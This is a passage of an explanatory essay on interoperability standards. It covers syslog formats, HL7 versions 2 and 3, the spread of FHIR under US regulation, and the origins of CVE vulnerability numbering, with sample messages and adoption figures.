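Because of these failures, receivers have to interpret whatever arrives. In one of Gerhards's examples, the timestamp is followed by "taghost sample message". "Taghost" could be the name of the machine, or the name of the program with the machine's name missing. A person can make a good guess, but no rule will be right every time. Another message, from a mainstream manufacturer, had no time or machine name, and he couldn't tell whether "[ERROR]" was a label or part of the text.

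His program tries a series of guesses. When they fail, he recommends reconfiguring the device or writing a custom parser in C for that type of message. The essay *The Syslog Hell* describes the same situation from a practitioner's side, with several supposed standards, each implemented wrongly more often than not. *Common Event Expression*, a post by Splunk, which sells log analysis, argues that vendors now spend their time tidying log files and building connectors, and that standards would let them concentrate on useful analysis.

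People can share the work of parsing syslog messages. Once somebody has written a parser for a particular firewall, everyone who uses the same logging program can use it, whereas a stricter format would require every manufacturer to change every product. A company that has already built hundreds of connectors may also be reluctant to make them unnecessary.

Vendors have tended to make their own repairs within the existing syslog message. AutoRABIT's *Common Event Format (CEF) Data* describes how ArcSight's format puts its own header and a list of named values after the ordinary syslog header. Any older collector can store such a message as text, and a newer one can read the fields, so a manufacturer can adopt the format without waiting for its customers to upgrade. But each such repair adds another format. The HelpSystems product supports the two official header styles and two more formats,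 JSON and LEEF, that follow neither.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that began in 2019, does the conversion at the receiving end. It defines a common model for a log record, with a time, a severity from 1 to 24, a body of free text and a set of named attributes, and it publishes recommended names for many of those attributes. Its collector accepts syslog messages in both the old and the new format and converts them, so an old switch can keep sending the same messages. Developers who write new software for OpenTelemetry also benefit, because each log line can carry an identifier that links it to the user request that produced it. The collector can't recover information the sender left out, so for messages in the old format the administrator still has to specify the device's time zone.

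## HL7 versions 2 and 3: hospital messages, and a successor few adopted

In the early 1980s an American hospital typically kept its billing and registration on a mainframe, while its laboratory, pharmacy and radiology departments bought smaller computers from other makers. The machines could not exchange data, so hospitals put a terminal for each one on the wards, and staff walked from terminal to terminal. Sending a patient's details automatically from registration to the laboratory required a custom connection between those two machines. Each connection could take months to write and cost $100,000 to $500,000, according to Spronk's *The early history of health Level 7*. Connecting every pair among ten systems would have required 45 connections, costing $4.5 million even at the lowest price.

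HL7, short for Health Level 7 after the top layer of a common model of computer networks, where applications exchange data, replaced many of these custom connections with standard messages. Version 2 has carried hospital messages since about 1990. HL7's members then spent more than a decade developing the more rigorous version 3, but few organisations adopted its messages without government backing.

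### A company gives away its format

Donald Simborg became head of computing at the University of California, San Francisco medical centre in 1976. By 1981 four of its computers, all from different manufacturers, were exchanging registration data in a format his team had written. In 1984 he founded a company to sell a similar system, StatLAN, but it struggled. The following year the company's board concluded that it needed a format nobody owned, though Simborg told Spronk that they "weren't trying to be charitable."

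HL7's founding meeting took place in March 1987. The organisers reported 75 attendees, but Sam Schultz, who ran computing at a Philadelphia hospital, had asked about 45 colleagues to come so that the press would take the meeting seriously. A small group had a first version, based mainly on StatLAN, ready by October, but it served only as a proof of concept. Version 2.0 followed in September 1988. Wes Rishel, its main author, recalled that they chose the new number partly because it sounded more mature.

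Version 2.1, published in June 1990, added laboratory results. This part came from Clement McDonald, a medical computing researcher at Indiana University, who had called for such a standard in an editorial that publishers rejected nine times. His group had already published a 16-page format through ASTM, an American standards body. Simborg arranged for McDonald and Rishel to meet at a Chicago airport, and in a day or so they worked out how to combine that format with HL7.

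HL7 had a rival, MEDIX, a committee of the engineering institute IEEE. MEDIX wanted to agree on a model of healthcare data before defining any messages, and never published a standard. When the president of SMS, one of the largest suppliers of hospital software, told McDonald that SMS would use MEDIX, McDonald replied that there was nothing to use yet. SMS joined HL7 in about 1989.

HL7's supporters claimed that it would cut the cost of a connection from about $100,000 to about $10,000. Hospitals paid for the connections, so they kept the savings. Makers of specialised departmental systems could now sell to hospitals that might otherwise have bought everything from a mainframe supplier. Hospitals began to require HL7 from their vendors, in effect making it mandatory. The large suppliers were losing income from custom connections and joined HL7 partly to keep watch on it. They thought its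 supporters wildly exaggerated the savings, though both sides had a commercial interest in the matter.

Adoption was still slow at first. Until HL7 opened an office in 1991, one man took orders for the standard on a fax machine in his dining room, and he received one or two a month. By the mid-1990s about 300 people were attending HL7's working meetings.

### A sodium result in version 2

Suppose that a laboratory finds a low level of sodium in a patient's blood. Its message to the ward might look like this:

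```
MSH|^~\&|LAB|NORTHGEN|WARDS|NORTHGEN|202610130214||ORU^R01|000417|P|2.5
PID|1||884213^^^NORTHGEN^MR||HALL^MARY||19580322|F
OBR|1|||2951-2^Sodium^LN|||202610130150
OBX|1|NM|2951-2^Sodium^LN||128|mmol/L|135-145|L|||F
ZLB|1|ANALYSER3
```

Each line is a segment, and its first three letters are its name. MSH is the header, PID identifies the patient, OBR describes the test the doctor ordered, and OBX holds the result. In the header, ORU^R01 combines the message type (ORU, a result) with the trigger event (R01), which caused the laboratory's computer to send the message.

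Vertical bars separate the fields, and a field's position determines its meaning. In the OBX segment, the fifth field is the value, the sixth is the unit, the seventh is the normal range, and the eighth is a flag, here L for low. The F in the eleventh field marks the result as final. Carets divide a field into parts, such as surname and first name. To leave an optional field empty, the sender writes the next bar immediately.

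A programmer could produce an HL7 message by putting text in the right order. MEDIX's supporters wanted to label each value with its name. Simborg thought they lost the argument partly because COBOL, the language the mainframe suppliers used, could not handle such labels.

The standard leaves segment names that begin with Z for local use, and this hospital invented the ZLB segment to record which machine analysed the sample. A hospital can therefore meet an unusual need without asking a committee, but other hospitals will not know what the segment means.

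A second laboratory could report the same result with this OBX segment:

```
OBX|1|ST|NA^Sodium, serum^L||128 (low)||||||F
```

This is also valid, but the value is text rather than a number, the unit and the range are missing, and the test has the laboratory's own code instead of one from LOINC, a public list of codes for medical tests. A ward program that checks for numbers outside the normal range would miss the problem. The two results would also be hard to put on one chart, because nothing in the messages links the code NA to 2951-2.

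Bender and Sartipi, in *HL7 FHIR*, describe version 2 connections as 80% standard and 20% local. They add that version 2 has no built-in support for identifiers that work across organisations, so patient number 884213 identifies Mary Hall at only one hospital. HL7's page *Product V2* describes the standard as partly a "framework for negotiations" over whatever it leaves out. These negotiations are manageable inside one hospital, where the laboratory and the wards have the same employer, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies*, it isn't practical for every organisation to reach a custom agreement with every other.

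The regional and state networks that pass records between American healthcare providers have to deal with these differences. *Standards Adoption Among Health Information Exchange Organizations* (Chang, Larson and Strawley, 2024) found that 46% of them translated laboratories' non-standard codes into LOINC. A third of those had to do this for all or most results. About a fifth said they lacked the resources for the work, although more than half reported no problems with it.

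### How many use version 2

HL7 usually says that over 95% of American healthcare organisations and more than 35 countries use version 2. The National Library of Medicine cites a 2024 HL7 brief for these figures, but *The Fast Health Interoperability Resources (FHIR) Standard*, a 2021 review, also gives them. Because the figures have stayed the same for years and have no published method, they are probably estimates rather than counts.

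Chang and colleagues provide better evidence, but only for the exchange networks, 77 of which answered their 2023 survey. Among the networks that described what they received, 78% routinely got version 2 messages of some kind, and 90% routinely got version 2 notices that patients had been admitted, discharged or transferred. A federal rule that requires hospitals to send such notices may explain part of the 90%, but the networks had been receiving them long before the rule.

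### Version 3 and its single model

Different HL7 committees maintained different segments without checking them against each other, so the same idea could take several forms. In 1996 HL7 decided to build the Reference Information Model (RIM), a single description of healthcare information from which committees would derive every message. Much of the thinking came from MEDIX, as Spronk explains in *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3*. The same approach had kept MEDIX, HL7's rival, from publishing anything.

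By 1999 the model had 130 classes, or kinds of thing it could describe, and 987 attributes, the facts it could record about them. A redesign then cut the classes to fewer than two dozen by making them much more abstract. This moved the complexity into the vocabulary, the codes used to specify what each abstract thing is.

In the redesigned model, Mary Hall's sodium test is an *act*. She is an *entity* (a person) in the *role* of patient, and she *participates* in the act as its subject. The laboratory is another entity, which participates by performing the test. An order for the test and the completed test belong to the same class, and a code called the "mood" distinguishes them.

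To design a message, a committee selected the parts of the RIM that its field needed, such as those for laboratory work, and narrowed them. It narrowed the result again for each kind of message, and software then turned it into a definition of an XML file. HL7 made this compulsory, stating in *RIM Maintenance and Tooling Documentation* that version 3 specifications "SHALL be based on a set of common models". Each country or region that adopted a message then narrowed it further for its own use.

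Bender and Sartipi, who had built software for version 3, write that most developers build large things by putting small ones together, but version 3 made them start with a model of everything and remove what they didn't need. The files sent between computers were complex because they reflected the model's structure. The XML definitions supplied with the standard could help to check a message but were not suitable for generating a program to handle it. One of the two led the development of a tool that could generate such programs. The work took about 18,000 hours, or roughly nine years for one person.

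Version 3 was also incompatible with version 2, so a hospital needed sophisticated translation software to connect the two. Existing ward computers could not even file messages from a version 3 laboratory system, whereas old syslog receivers could at least file messages in Gerhards's new format.

Systems built on version 3's single model were not always compatible. Ontario and Alberta built their patient registries from the same specification, but the two were incompatible and behaved differently when someone merged duplicate records. In *FHIR HL7v3 comparison*, an exchange on a Canadian health-technology forum, a version 3 consultant wrote that Canada, the UK and the Netherlands all had electronic prescribing systems based on version 3, but that these would need a lot of conversion to work together. HL7 Watch's *The Dialects of RIM* (2007), a post on a blog critical of version 3, listed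 at least seven variants of the model itself, including the edition that ISO had adopted and one that the British had rebuilt.

### Governments as customers

Version 2 worked less well between organisations, which mattered most to governments that wanted national health records. By 2011, according to Spronk, nationwide exchanges in England, the Netherlands, Finland and Estonia used version 3 messages, as did parts of Canada.

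Canada Health Infoway, the publicly funded agency for electronic health records, paid only for record projects that used version 3. Its chief technology officer said that version 2 worked very well within departments and between pairs of systems, but that exchange across a province or the country needed stricter vocabulary. Software companies objected that the upgrade would be expensive and that few customers wanted it. Schick reports on the trade site ITBusiness.ca that only one of the 6,000 sites using products from Interfaceware, which sells HL7 software, used version 3. A manager at the company compared early adopters to people who learn Latin and then have nobody to speak it with. Infoway offered toolkits and training, and received $7.4 million to support and maintain the standard in Canada.

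In England, version 3 was part of the National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and included the Spine, a central system for patient records. Richard Granger, who ran the programme, told a parliamentary committee in April 2007 that health-computing specialists had believed HL7 was mature, and that this "was completely untrue". His staff had to specify many messages themselves. According to the blog HL7 Watch (2011), the UK Computing Research Committee warned the same MPs that, as far as it knew, nobody had ever implemented version 3 on a large scale. A commenter on the blog thought Granger was blaming the standard for his own programme's failures. *Lessons from the NHS National Programme for IT*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gives this view some support. It found that the health service had rushed to sign its contracts before its messaging standards were ready.

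The estimated cost of the whole programme rose from £2.3 billion over three years to £12.7 billion over eleven, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *NHS Cancels £12 Billion IT Program*. These figures cover far more than messages, and no available source gives the share due to version 3.

### The Clinical Document Architecture

The most widely used product of version 3 was a document rather than a message. The Clinical Document Architecture (CDA) grew out of a 1997 meeting in New Hampshire, where a small group of doctors and software vendors sketched a way to mark up clinical documents in XML. HL7 published the first release in 2000 and the second in 2005. A CDA document, such as a discharge letter, has a header that identifies the patient and the author, and a body that people can read. It may also contain coded entries that follow the RIM. A receiving computer that can't process the codes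 can still show the letter to a doctor, so a hospital can send CDA documents before neighbouring hospitals upgrade.

The English health service decided in 2007 to use CDA for its future clinical messages. HL7 Watch's *Connecting for Health* (2007) celebrated this as a rejection of version 3 by its biggest supporter. Tim Benson, who had worked on health messaging since the 1980s, replied that the chosen release itself implemented version 3, with readable text added for recipients whose older systems could not process the coded data. Both descriptions are fair, since the health service kept the version 3 model but stopped requiring every receiver to process the coded data.

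In the United States, 93% of the exchange networks that Chang and colleagues surveyed sent CDA documents or made them available at least sometimes, and 90% received them. Federal payments, as well as CDA's design, help explain this. MITRE's *History of FHIR* notes that the federal Meaningful Use criteria included a version of CDA, and the government paid doctors and hospitals that met the criteria. The coded entries worked less well than the text. The research review *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* reports that even certified systems often broke the CDA rules and used different terms for the same concept, so staff had to reconcile the documents by hand.

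### The dispute of August 2011

In early 2011, HL7's board set up a task force to take a "fresh look" at its standards. That August, Grahame Grieve, an Australian software engineer who had helped develop version 3, argued both sides of the question on his blog, Health Intersections.

In *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011), Grieve wrote that version 3 worked quite well for anyone prepared to adopt the whole system and pay for the necessary skills. He thought it had failed because HL7 wanted a general standard that many kinds of people could use, often because somebody else had chosen it for them, and they would not make that investment.

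His main explanation was that the designers had tried to impose consistency on healthcare, which is inconsistent for reasons outside HL7's control. They had also kept the standard independent of any particular technology, which only made it more expensive to implement. They had to do all the modelling at the start because later changes would be so costly, and the resulting models were too big to use without a large programme and expert help. When people tried version 3, they found that computers could interpret data consistently, but doctors still couldn't use it as they needed.

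The companion post, *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011), noted that other standards bodies had started on the same modelling project and given up, whereas HL7 had finished it. Several national programmes had needed more than version 2 could offer, had few alternatives, and made version 3 work. CDA was in wide use. Grieve also argued that nobody would have set up a task force if version 3 didn't matter.

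Grieve advertised only the second post, but the first got five times as many page views and ten times as many comments. He summarised the replies in *v3 has failed?* (2011). Defenders pointed to CDA, the national programmes, several record systems built on the RIM, and a format for drug labels. Some said that version 3 had attempted something impossibly hard. Grieve had thought so until he drafted an alternative, which later became FHIR, and concluded that version 3 made a hard problem harder. Nobody really disputed his narrower claim that version 3 as it stood could not take HL7 forward. He gave a "slim points victory" to the argument that version 3 had failed.

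The two posts measure success differently. Version 3 succeeded as a piece of modelling and as a tool for governments with enough money, but HL7 had started the work to replace version 2, and version 3 did not do that.

### Why version 2 stayed

Several commenters told Grieve that HL7 should invest in better tools. The existing tools were certainly poor, and Spronk writes that they produced so many errors and warnings that users had to know which to ignore. But much of the demand for tools came from the standard's complexity, since nobody needed 18,000 hours of programming to write a version 2 message. Infoway spent public money on toolkits to try to solve the same problem. Grieve compared the idea to giving away software to rescue CORBA, an older standard for connecting programs, which many developers had abandoned. Better tools would probably have made the national programmes cheaper, but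 they would not have given an ordinary hospital a reason to switch.

The lack of buyers was a more serious problem. In the United States, the parts of version 3 that spread were CDA, which had federal money behind it, and the drug-label format, which the drug regulator required. Version 3 messages did not qualify for the federal programme that subsidised electronic records, and few American organisations used them. CDA was also easier to receive, so government support may not explain the whole difference. In Canada, funding for one kind of project was not enough by itself, because software companies also considered what their other customers wanted.

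The most important reason for the outcome seems to be that most of those customers already had version 2. Its faults appear mainly when data leaves the hospital, but hospitals bought most of their connections to link their own departments. Local agreements worked for those connections, and version 3 offered little to justify a new system that could not exchange data with the old ones. A simpler successor would have met the same resistance. FHIR is much simpler than version 3, but in 2023 only 17% of the networks surveyed by Chang and colleagues were receiving data through it.

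Complexity made this worse in two ways. It made switching so expensive that only governments would pay for it, and it limited what they got for their money, since each country's version was different. The consultant on the Canadian forum observed that enthusiasts for version 3 tended to be version 3 consultants. Another participant said that the standard wasn't to blame and that projects fail for many other reasons. That is plausible for England, where the whole programme was in trouble, but it doesn't explain why so few organisations chose version 3 when they had a choice.

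Version 3 has also become hard to remove where governments installed it. In July 2026, NHS England's *API and integration catalogue* still listed 19 version 3 interfaces, including those for hospital referrals and child protection. NHS England's *Our API technologies* warns developers that using them "can be hard work" and recommends a newer kind of interface wherever one exists. The version 3 prescription interface is officially obsolete but still running, and NHS England's *Electronic Prescription Service* gives no retirement date for it.

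## FHIR: a simpler design followed by a mandate

Grahame Grieve's 2011 draft for a successor to version 3 became Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). Most American hospitals now offer patients some access to their records through it. FHIR is much simpler than version 3, but American regulators also made it compulsory, so either fact could explain its spread. The timing helps separate these explanations, because developers had built FHIR into the main hospital products before any rule required it.

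### One result, fetched over the web

FHIR divides health data into resources, each of which describes one kind of thing, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result. Mary Hall's low sodium result, which took five coded lines in version 2, could look like this:

```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "417",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "2951-2", "display": "Sodium" } ] },
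  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/884213" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-10-13T01:50:00Z",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 128, "unit": "mmol/L" }
}
```

The format is JSON, and every value has a label, so a programmer who has never worked in a hospital can see that the sodium was 128. (A real resource would have one more entry, identifying LOINC as the source of the code.) The "subject" line points to a separate resource for the patient, which a program can fetch if it needs her name.

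Each resource has its own address on the hospital's server, and a program reads it much as a browser reads a web page. The request `GET /Observation/417` returns the result above, while `GET /Observation?patient=884213&code=2951-2` returns all of Mary Hall's sodium results. Other requests create or change a resource.

In version 2, the laboratory's computer sends a message when something happens, and every new receiver needs another connection. FHIR can also carry such messages, but more commonly the hospital runs one server and each receiver requests the data it needs. Each new receiver then adds little programming work for the sender, though someone still has to decide whether to give it access.

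### What the designers left out

FHIR's designers normally include a piece of data in a resource only if 80% of the relevant systems will use it, according to MITRE. Senders put anything rarer in an extension, an extra field that links to a public definition. The core patient resource has no field for race, for example, because hospitals in most countries don't record it, so the American guide adds one as an extension. A program that doesn't recognise an extension can skip it and read the rest, unless the sender has marked it as changing the meaning of the whole resource. Version 2's local segments did a similar job, but nobody outside the hospital could look up what they meant.

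The core rules are very loose. An Observation needs only a status and a code, and the code can be plain text, so a valid laboratory result can record only that a sodium test is final, with no patient and no value. Profiles add stricter rules for using a resource in one country or for one purpose. The American profile for laboratory results, published in a guide called US Core, requires a patient and, wherever a suitable one exists, a LOINC code. It also requires software to be able to handle a time and a value.

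FHIR's profiles are less risky than version 3's national variants because a resource that follows a profile is still an ordinary resource, so a program written for the core rules can open it. A Dutch program could find the value in an American test result, but it would need a translation table if the two countries' profiles called for different test codes.

### Working software before approval

HL7 published FHIR on the web, free for anyone to read and use. Volunteers and companies ran public test servers filled with invented patient records, so programmers could try requests without involving a hospital. From 2012, HL7 also held connectathons, where programmers from different organisations try to connect their systems to each other.

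FHIR resources had to be tested to advance. MITRE describes a scale on which a resource starts as a draft at level 0 and reaches level 2 only after programmers have tested it between several systems at a connectathon. Level 5 requires live use in at least five systems across at least two countries. After that, a resource can become "normative", which means that later versions must not break programs that already use it. The patient and observation resources became normative in 2019, with Release 4. Version 3's committees, by contrast, had finished the model before most people could try it.

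FHIR grew from 49 resources in its first trial version to 145, but a programmer who wants only laboratory results can ignore nearly all of them. This was not true of HL7 version 3's model.

### Choice first, then compulsion

| Date | Event | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | HL7 publishes the first trial version, and the SMART project adopts FHIR | Nothing |
| December 2014 | The Argonaut Project begins | Nothing |
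| October 2015 | New US certification criteria for records software | Certified software must let apps read records, in any format |
| December 2016 | 21st Century Cures Act | Developers must offer interfaces usable "without special effort", in any format |
| January 2018 | Apple announces Health Records | Nothing |
| May 2020 | Certification rule under the Cures Act | Certified software must offer FHIR by the end of 2022 |
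| July 2021 | Medicare's agency starts enforcing its first rule for insurers | Insurers in federal programmes must let members' apps read their data through FHIR |
| January 2026 | Second insurer rule, first stage | Most of these insurers must decide requests for advance approval of treatment within seven days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| January 2027 | Second insurer rule, second stage | The insurers must offer FHIR interfaces to doctors and other insurers, and for advance approval |

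The early stage was voluntary, but the government had already had some influence. Since 2010, a federal grant had funded SMART, a project at Harvard Medical School and Boston Children's Hospital that aimed to let doctors add apps to any records system. The project contributed SMART on FHIR, which lets users give apps permission to read their data. An app sends the user to the hospital's own login page, so it never receives the password. The user approves access to specific data, such as laboratory results, and the hospital's server gives the app a temporary key to them.

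In the Argonaut Project, Epic, Cerner, MEDITECH and several other software companies joined with hospital groups such as the Mayo Clinic to write a short guide to using FHIR and SMART for the most common patient data. Epic, Cerner and MEDITECH have the most hospital customers of any records developers, so a few companies could put one format into most of the country's hospitals. Their joining the project was roughly the public commitment by large senders that would have reassured the hesitant firms in Farrell and Saloner's model. Apple then used the same guide to let patients download their records to an iPhone, starting with about a dozen hospital groups, which gave the hospitals that joined a benefit their patients could see.

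By that time, many products already supported FHIR. MITRE, citing a 2018 analysis, reports that 87% of American hospitals used certified software with FHIR interfaces by 2019. The 2015 criteria had required developers to offer an interface but had not specified which one, and many chose FHIR.

The 2020 rule turned that choice into a requirement. Certification is formally voluntary for developers, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, cuts the annual payment increase of hospitals that don't use certified software. As a result, few hospitals would buy anything else. By 2024 over 99% of hospitals had certified software, whereas under 10% had fully electronic records in 2008, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, an article on ONC's survey data.

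The rules for insurers cover advance approval of treatments, which is still handled largely through phone calls, faxes and separate websites. Three FHIR guides let a doctor's software ask whether a treatment needs approval, fetch the insurer's questions, and send the request. *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government announced tests of these guides on 12 November 2026. A ten-week test starting that day would end about three weeks after the deadline of 1 January 2027.

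### A looser certification programme that kept FHIR

In December 2025 ONC proposed shrinking the certification programme and withdrew some earlier proposals to expand it, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. It proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria and revising seven more. The 34 did not include the FHIR interface criterion or the criteria for advance approval that ONC had added that summer, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. ONC received more than 6,400 comments, TechTarget reports.

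The final rule, released in October 2026, did not go nearly as far. It removes 14 criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 alone, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* and Vaidya's (2026) *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC also postponed its decisions on the rules against withholding data. Developers must still support the older CDA documents for patients who move between providers, but they no longer have to show doctors how built-in prediction tools were trained and tested, according to Pennic's (2026) *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

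This deregulation favours FHIR. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that ONC is removing criteria "not based on FHIR" in substance, together with long lists of required functions, to build future requirements on FHIR interfaces. A developer with limited staff now has fewer competing obligations. In November 2026, a separate privacy rule added some pressure from the patient's side by requiring free transfers of records to personal health apps, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026).

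### What hospitals say they offer

The best series of figures comes from an American Hospital Association survey funded by ONC. The person who knows most about a hospital's computers, typically the chief information officer, completes the survey. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals replied, 51% of those invited, and ONC weighted the answers to adjust for the kinds of hospital that reply less often. A hospital counts as offering FHIR access if at least one of its sites does.

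In 2018, 46% of hospitals let patients read their records through some kind of outside app. The share was 70% in 2019, when Medicare began to require software that met the 2015 criteria, and still 70% in 2021, according to PatientEngagementHIT. FHIR access also rose and then leveled off. In *Growth of Health IT-Enabled Patient Engagement Capabilities Among U.S. Hospitals*, Gabriel, Richwine and colleagues (2025) found that the share of hospitals offering it to inpatients rose from 56% in 2021 to 68% in 2022, as the developers' deadline approached, and was 69% in both 2023 and 2024.

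So uptake jumped around the deadlines and stayed nearly flat in between, as one would expect if the mandate caused much of the increase. But the mandate doesn't easily explain the plateau. Since January 2023 every user of certified software has had to have a FHIR interface available, and almost every hospital uses certified software. Yet in 2024 only 70% said that patients could use FHIR apps in any setting. Perhaps some hospitals never switched the interface on, or whoever filled in the form didn't know it was there.

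A hospital's records supplier seems to matter a great deal. Among customers of the leading records developer, 83% offered FHIR access, compared with 56% of other hospitals. For-profit hospitals stand out because 81% offered some kind of app access but only 26% offered it through FHIR. Large chains own many of them, so decisions at a few head offices may account for most of the difference. Their trade body, FAH (2025), told the government that FHIR interfaces for patients were not fully rolled out, that access for doctors' apps was harder still, and that the administrative work of admitting outside apps discouraged some hospitals.

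### What people use

Those figures don't count requests from apps. ONC's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026) comes closer to measuring use, because hospitals also reported how they exchange data with outside products such as glucose monitors, video appointments and scheduling systems. A "standards-based" interface here means one like FHIR, not a developer's private interface or a version 2 connection.

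| Purpose, 2024 | Hospitals doing it by any method | Hospitals using a standards-based interface |
|---|---|---|
| Letting patients' apps read records | about 90% | 71% |
| Bringing in clinical data | 91% | 52% |
| Sending out clinical data | 83% | 39% |
| Bringing in administrative data | 87% | 35% |
| Sending out administrative data | 86% | 32% |

Hospitals also reported these figures themselves, and a hospital counts if it has even one connected product. Even so, FHIR's share is much lower wherever the certification rules did not specifically require it.

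In a survey reported by HIT Consultant, 73% of digital health companies used standards-based interfaces, mainly FHIR, to link with records systems. The share was 75% among companies that connected to several systems and 25% among those that connected to only one. This fits the case for a common format, since a company that connects to only one system gains little from it. The companies complained about high fees, a shortage of test data, and interfaces that exposed too few kinds of data. A newer questionnaire from UCSF (2025) separates companies that use FHIR "extensively" from those that use it "in a limited way", which the 73% figure does not.

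The evidence for patients is weaker. *Patient Access to Online Health Records Soars in 2024* (Pennic, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who look at their records online more than doubled in a decade, increasingly through apps. But a hospital's own portal app can read the records database without using FHIR, so this growth could have happened even if very few people used the interfaces that the law requires.

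Better counts may come from software developers and insurers. ONC had planned to collect several measures from developers, but in 2025 it stopped enforcing all but one, the use of FHIR in apps. The December proposal would make that permanent, according to ONC's fact sheet on it, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The second insurer rule also requires insurers to report each year to the agency that runs Medicare how many members had data sent to an app of their choice.

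### Other countries

HL7 and Firely, a Dutch company that sells FHIR software, survey experts around the world about FHIR every year. In April 2025 they received 82 responses from 52 countries, and over 70% of the countries reported active use for at least a few national purposes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025). Many also reported weak enforcement, too little funding, and the use of several incompatible versions. The 2026 survey drew 101 responses from 63 countries. It found further growth and more support from regulators, according to Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability*.

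These results show where national projects exist but give little information about how many hospitals take part. The respondents are mostly leaders of HL7's national branches and of standards programmes, who have good reason to be optimistic, and HL7 International's *Global Insights on FHIR Adoption, Regulation, and Implementation* (2025) describes the findings as mainly qualitative. Firely notes that the American entry for 2026 is based on two respondents, one of them anonymous. They were satisfied or very satisfied with the rate of adoption.

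### Design or mandate

The argument that FHIR spread because of its design rests mainly on the years before 2020. Developers had to offer some interface, and they could have tied apps to their products by offering their own, but the largest of them met to agree on FHIR. It was much easier to agree on than version 3 because any web programmer could try it in an afternoon.

The voluntary period was not entirely voluntary, because developers knew after December 2016 that rules on interfaces were coming, and adopting a format that officials visibly liked was an easy way to prepare. FHIR also benefited from timing. It arrived when nearly every American hospital had electronic records and most patients had smartphones, and version 3 had neither advantage. No one can test how a clumsier standard would have fared in the 2010s, or how FHIR would have fared without the certification rule.

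The evidence that the mandate mattered is the jumps in 2019 and 2022 and the lower figures for exchange that the rules didn't cover. However, about half of hospitals let patients submit their own readings, such as blood glucose, through standards-based apps, although no rule required it. Most of those hospitals had already built the interface, so the added use took little extra work, and the mandate may have contributed to it as well.

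A third explanation, that FHIR spread more easily where it had no existing connections to replace, fits the table of uses just as well. Patients' phones had no earlier connection to hospital records. Laboratories, monitors and scheduling systems did, often through version 2, and FHIR is behind in those uses. FHIR may have done better than version 3 partly because its promoters started with a new use, while version 3's promoters tried to replace connections that worked.

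Most likely, FHIR's design determined which format developers chose, and the mandate determined how many hospitals made it available. Neither has yet moved much existing traffic onto FHIR. Moving advance approval onto it will be harder, because insurers and hospitals already have ways of doing it and the 2027 deadline binds insurers more directly than hospitals. In 2024 about a third of hospitals used a standards-based interface for any administrative purpose, which is a baseline for judging whether the new rule changes what people use.

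## Vulnerability identifiers and security advisories

People who run software need a name for each security flaw so that they can tell whether two warnings concern the same problem. They also need to know which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) supplies the name as a shared number. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for security advisories, the fuller documents in which vendors describe flaws and their repairs. CVE numbers spread with little legal compulsion, and security tools worldwide rely on them. CSAF and its predecessor go back to 2011, but when researchers counted in 2024, very few vendors published advisories in the format.

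### A common name for each flaw

In 1996 security teams warned about phf, a sample program that came with popular web servers and let outsiders run commands on them. Each team had its own name for the problem. The CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University used the advisory number CA-96.06, while ISS, a maker of network scanners, used http-cgi-phf. An administrator whose two scanners reported different names had to work out by hand whether they referred to the same flaw.

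David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list of vulnerabilities, CVE, in January 1999, and MITRE opened it that September. It began with 321 entries, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026), and the phf vulnerability became CVE-1999-0067. Each entry held a number, a short description and references to existing advisories. Scanner makers could keep their own databases and names and add one column for the CVE number. Customers who wanted to combine results from several products had a reason to ask for that column. Unlike HL7 version 3, which required hospitals to replace working connections, CVE did not require replacing existing systems.

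At first a board of experts voted on every entry. A flaw that the board had not yet accepted carried the prefix CAN, for candidate, so its identifier changed when the board accepted it. This was awkward, and MITRE dropped the prefix in 2005.

### Who gives out the numbers

MITRE still runs the programme, with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it has delegated most of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). These are mainly software companies that number the flaws in their own products, along with security firms, national response teams and open-source projects. Thompson, Boshar and colleagues counted 379 CNAs in March 2024 in *Navigating the Patchwork*, a study presented at an IEEE conference in 2025.

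Suppose that a researcher finds a way around the password check in FileServer, an invented product from an invented company, Exampleware. She tells Exampleware, which is a CNA and takes a number from a block it reserved earlier. Both sides can use the number in private while the engineers write a fix. On the day of the release, Exampleware publishes the record. For a product that no CNA covers, the researcher can go to a "CNA of last resort". In outline, the smallest record Exampleware may publish looks like this:

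```
CVE-1900-1234
Product:      Exampleware FileServer
Affected:     4.0 up to, but not including, 4.2.2
Description:  A remote user can skip the password check on the management page.
Reference:    Exampleware advisory 17
```

The severity score, type of weakness and repair instructions are all optional in the record. Exampleware had to diagnose the flaw anyway, so writing the record takes a few minutes. Even a poorly written record gives people a name for the flaw.

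Exampleware also benefits from being a CNA. It decides when the record appears and how the record describes its own product, and outsiders can no longer easily assign CVE numbers to its bugs without asking the company. The Linux kernel developers became a CNA in February 2024 and assign CVE numbers very freely. Their stated reason is that "any bug could be a security bug" (Jericho, 2026, *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*). They know that some of their entries are not vulnerabilities, and they were the third-largest source of CVE numbers in 2025.

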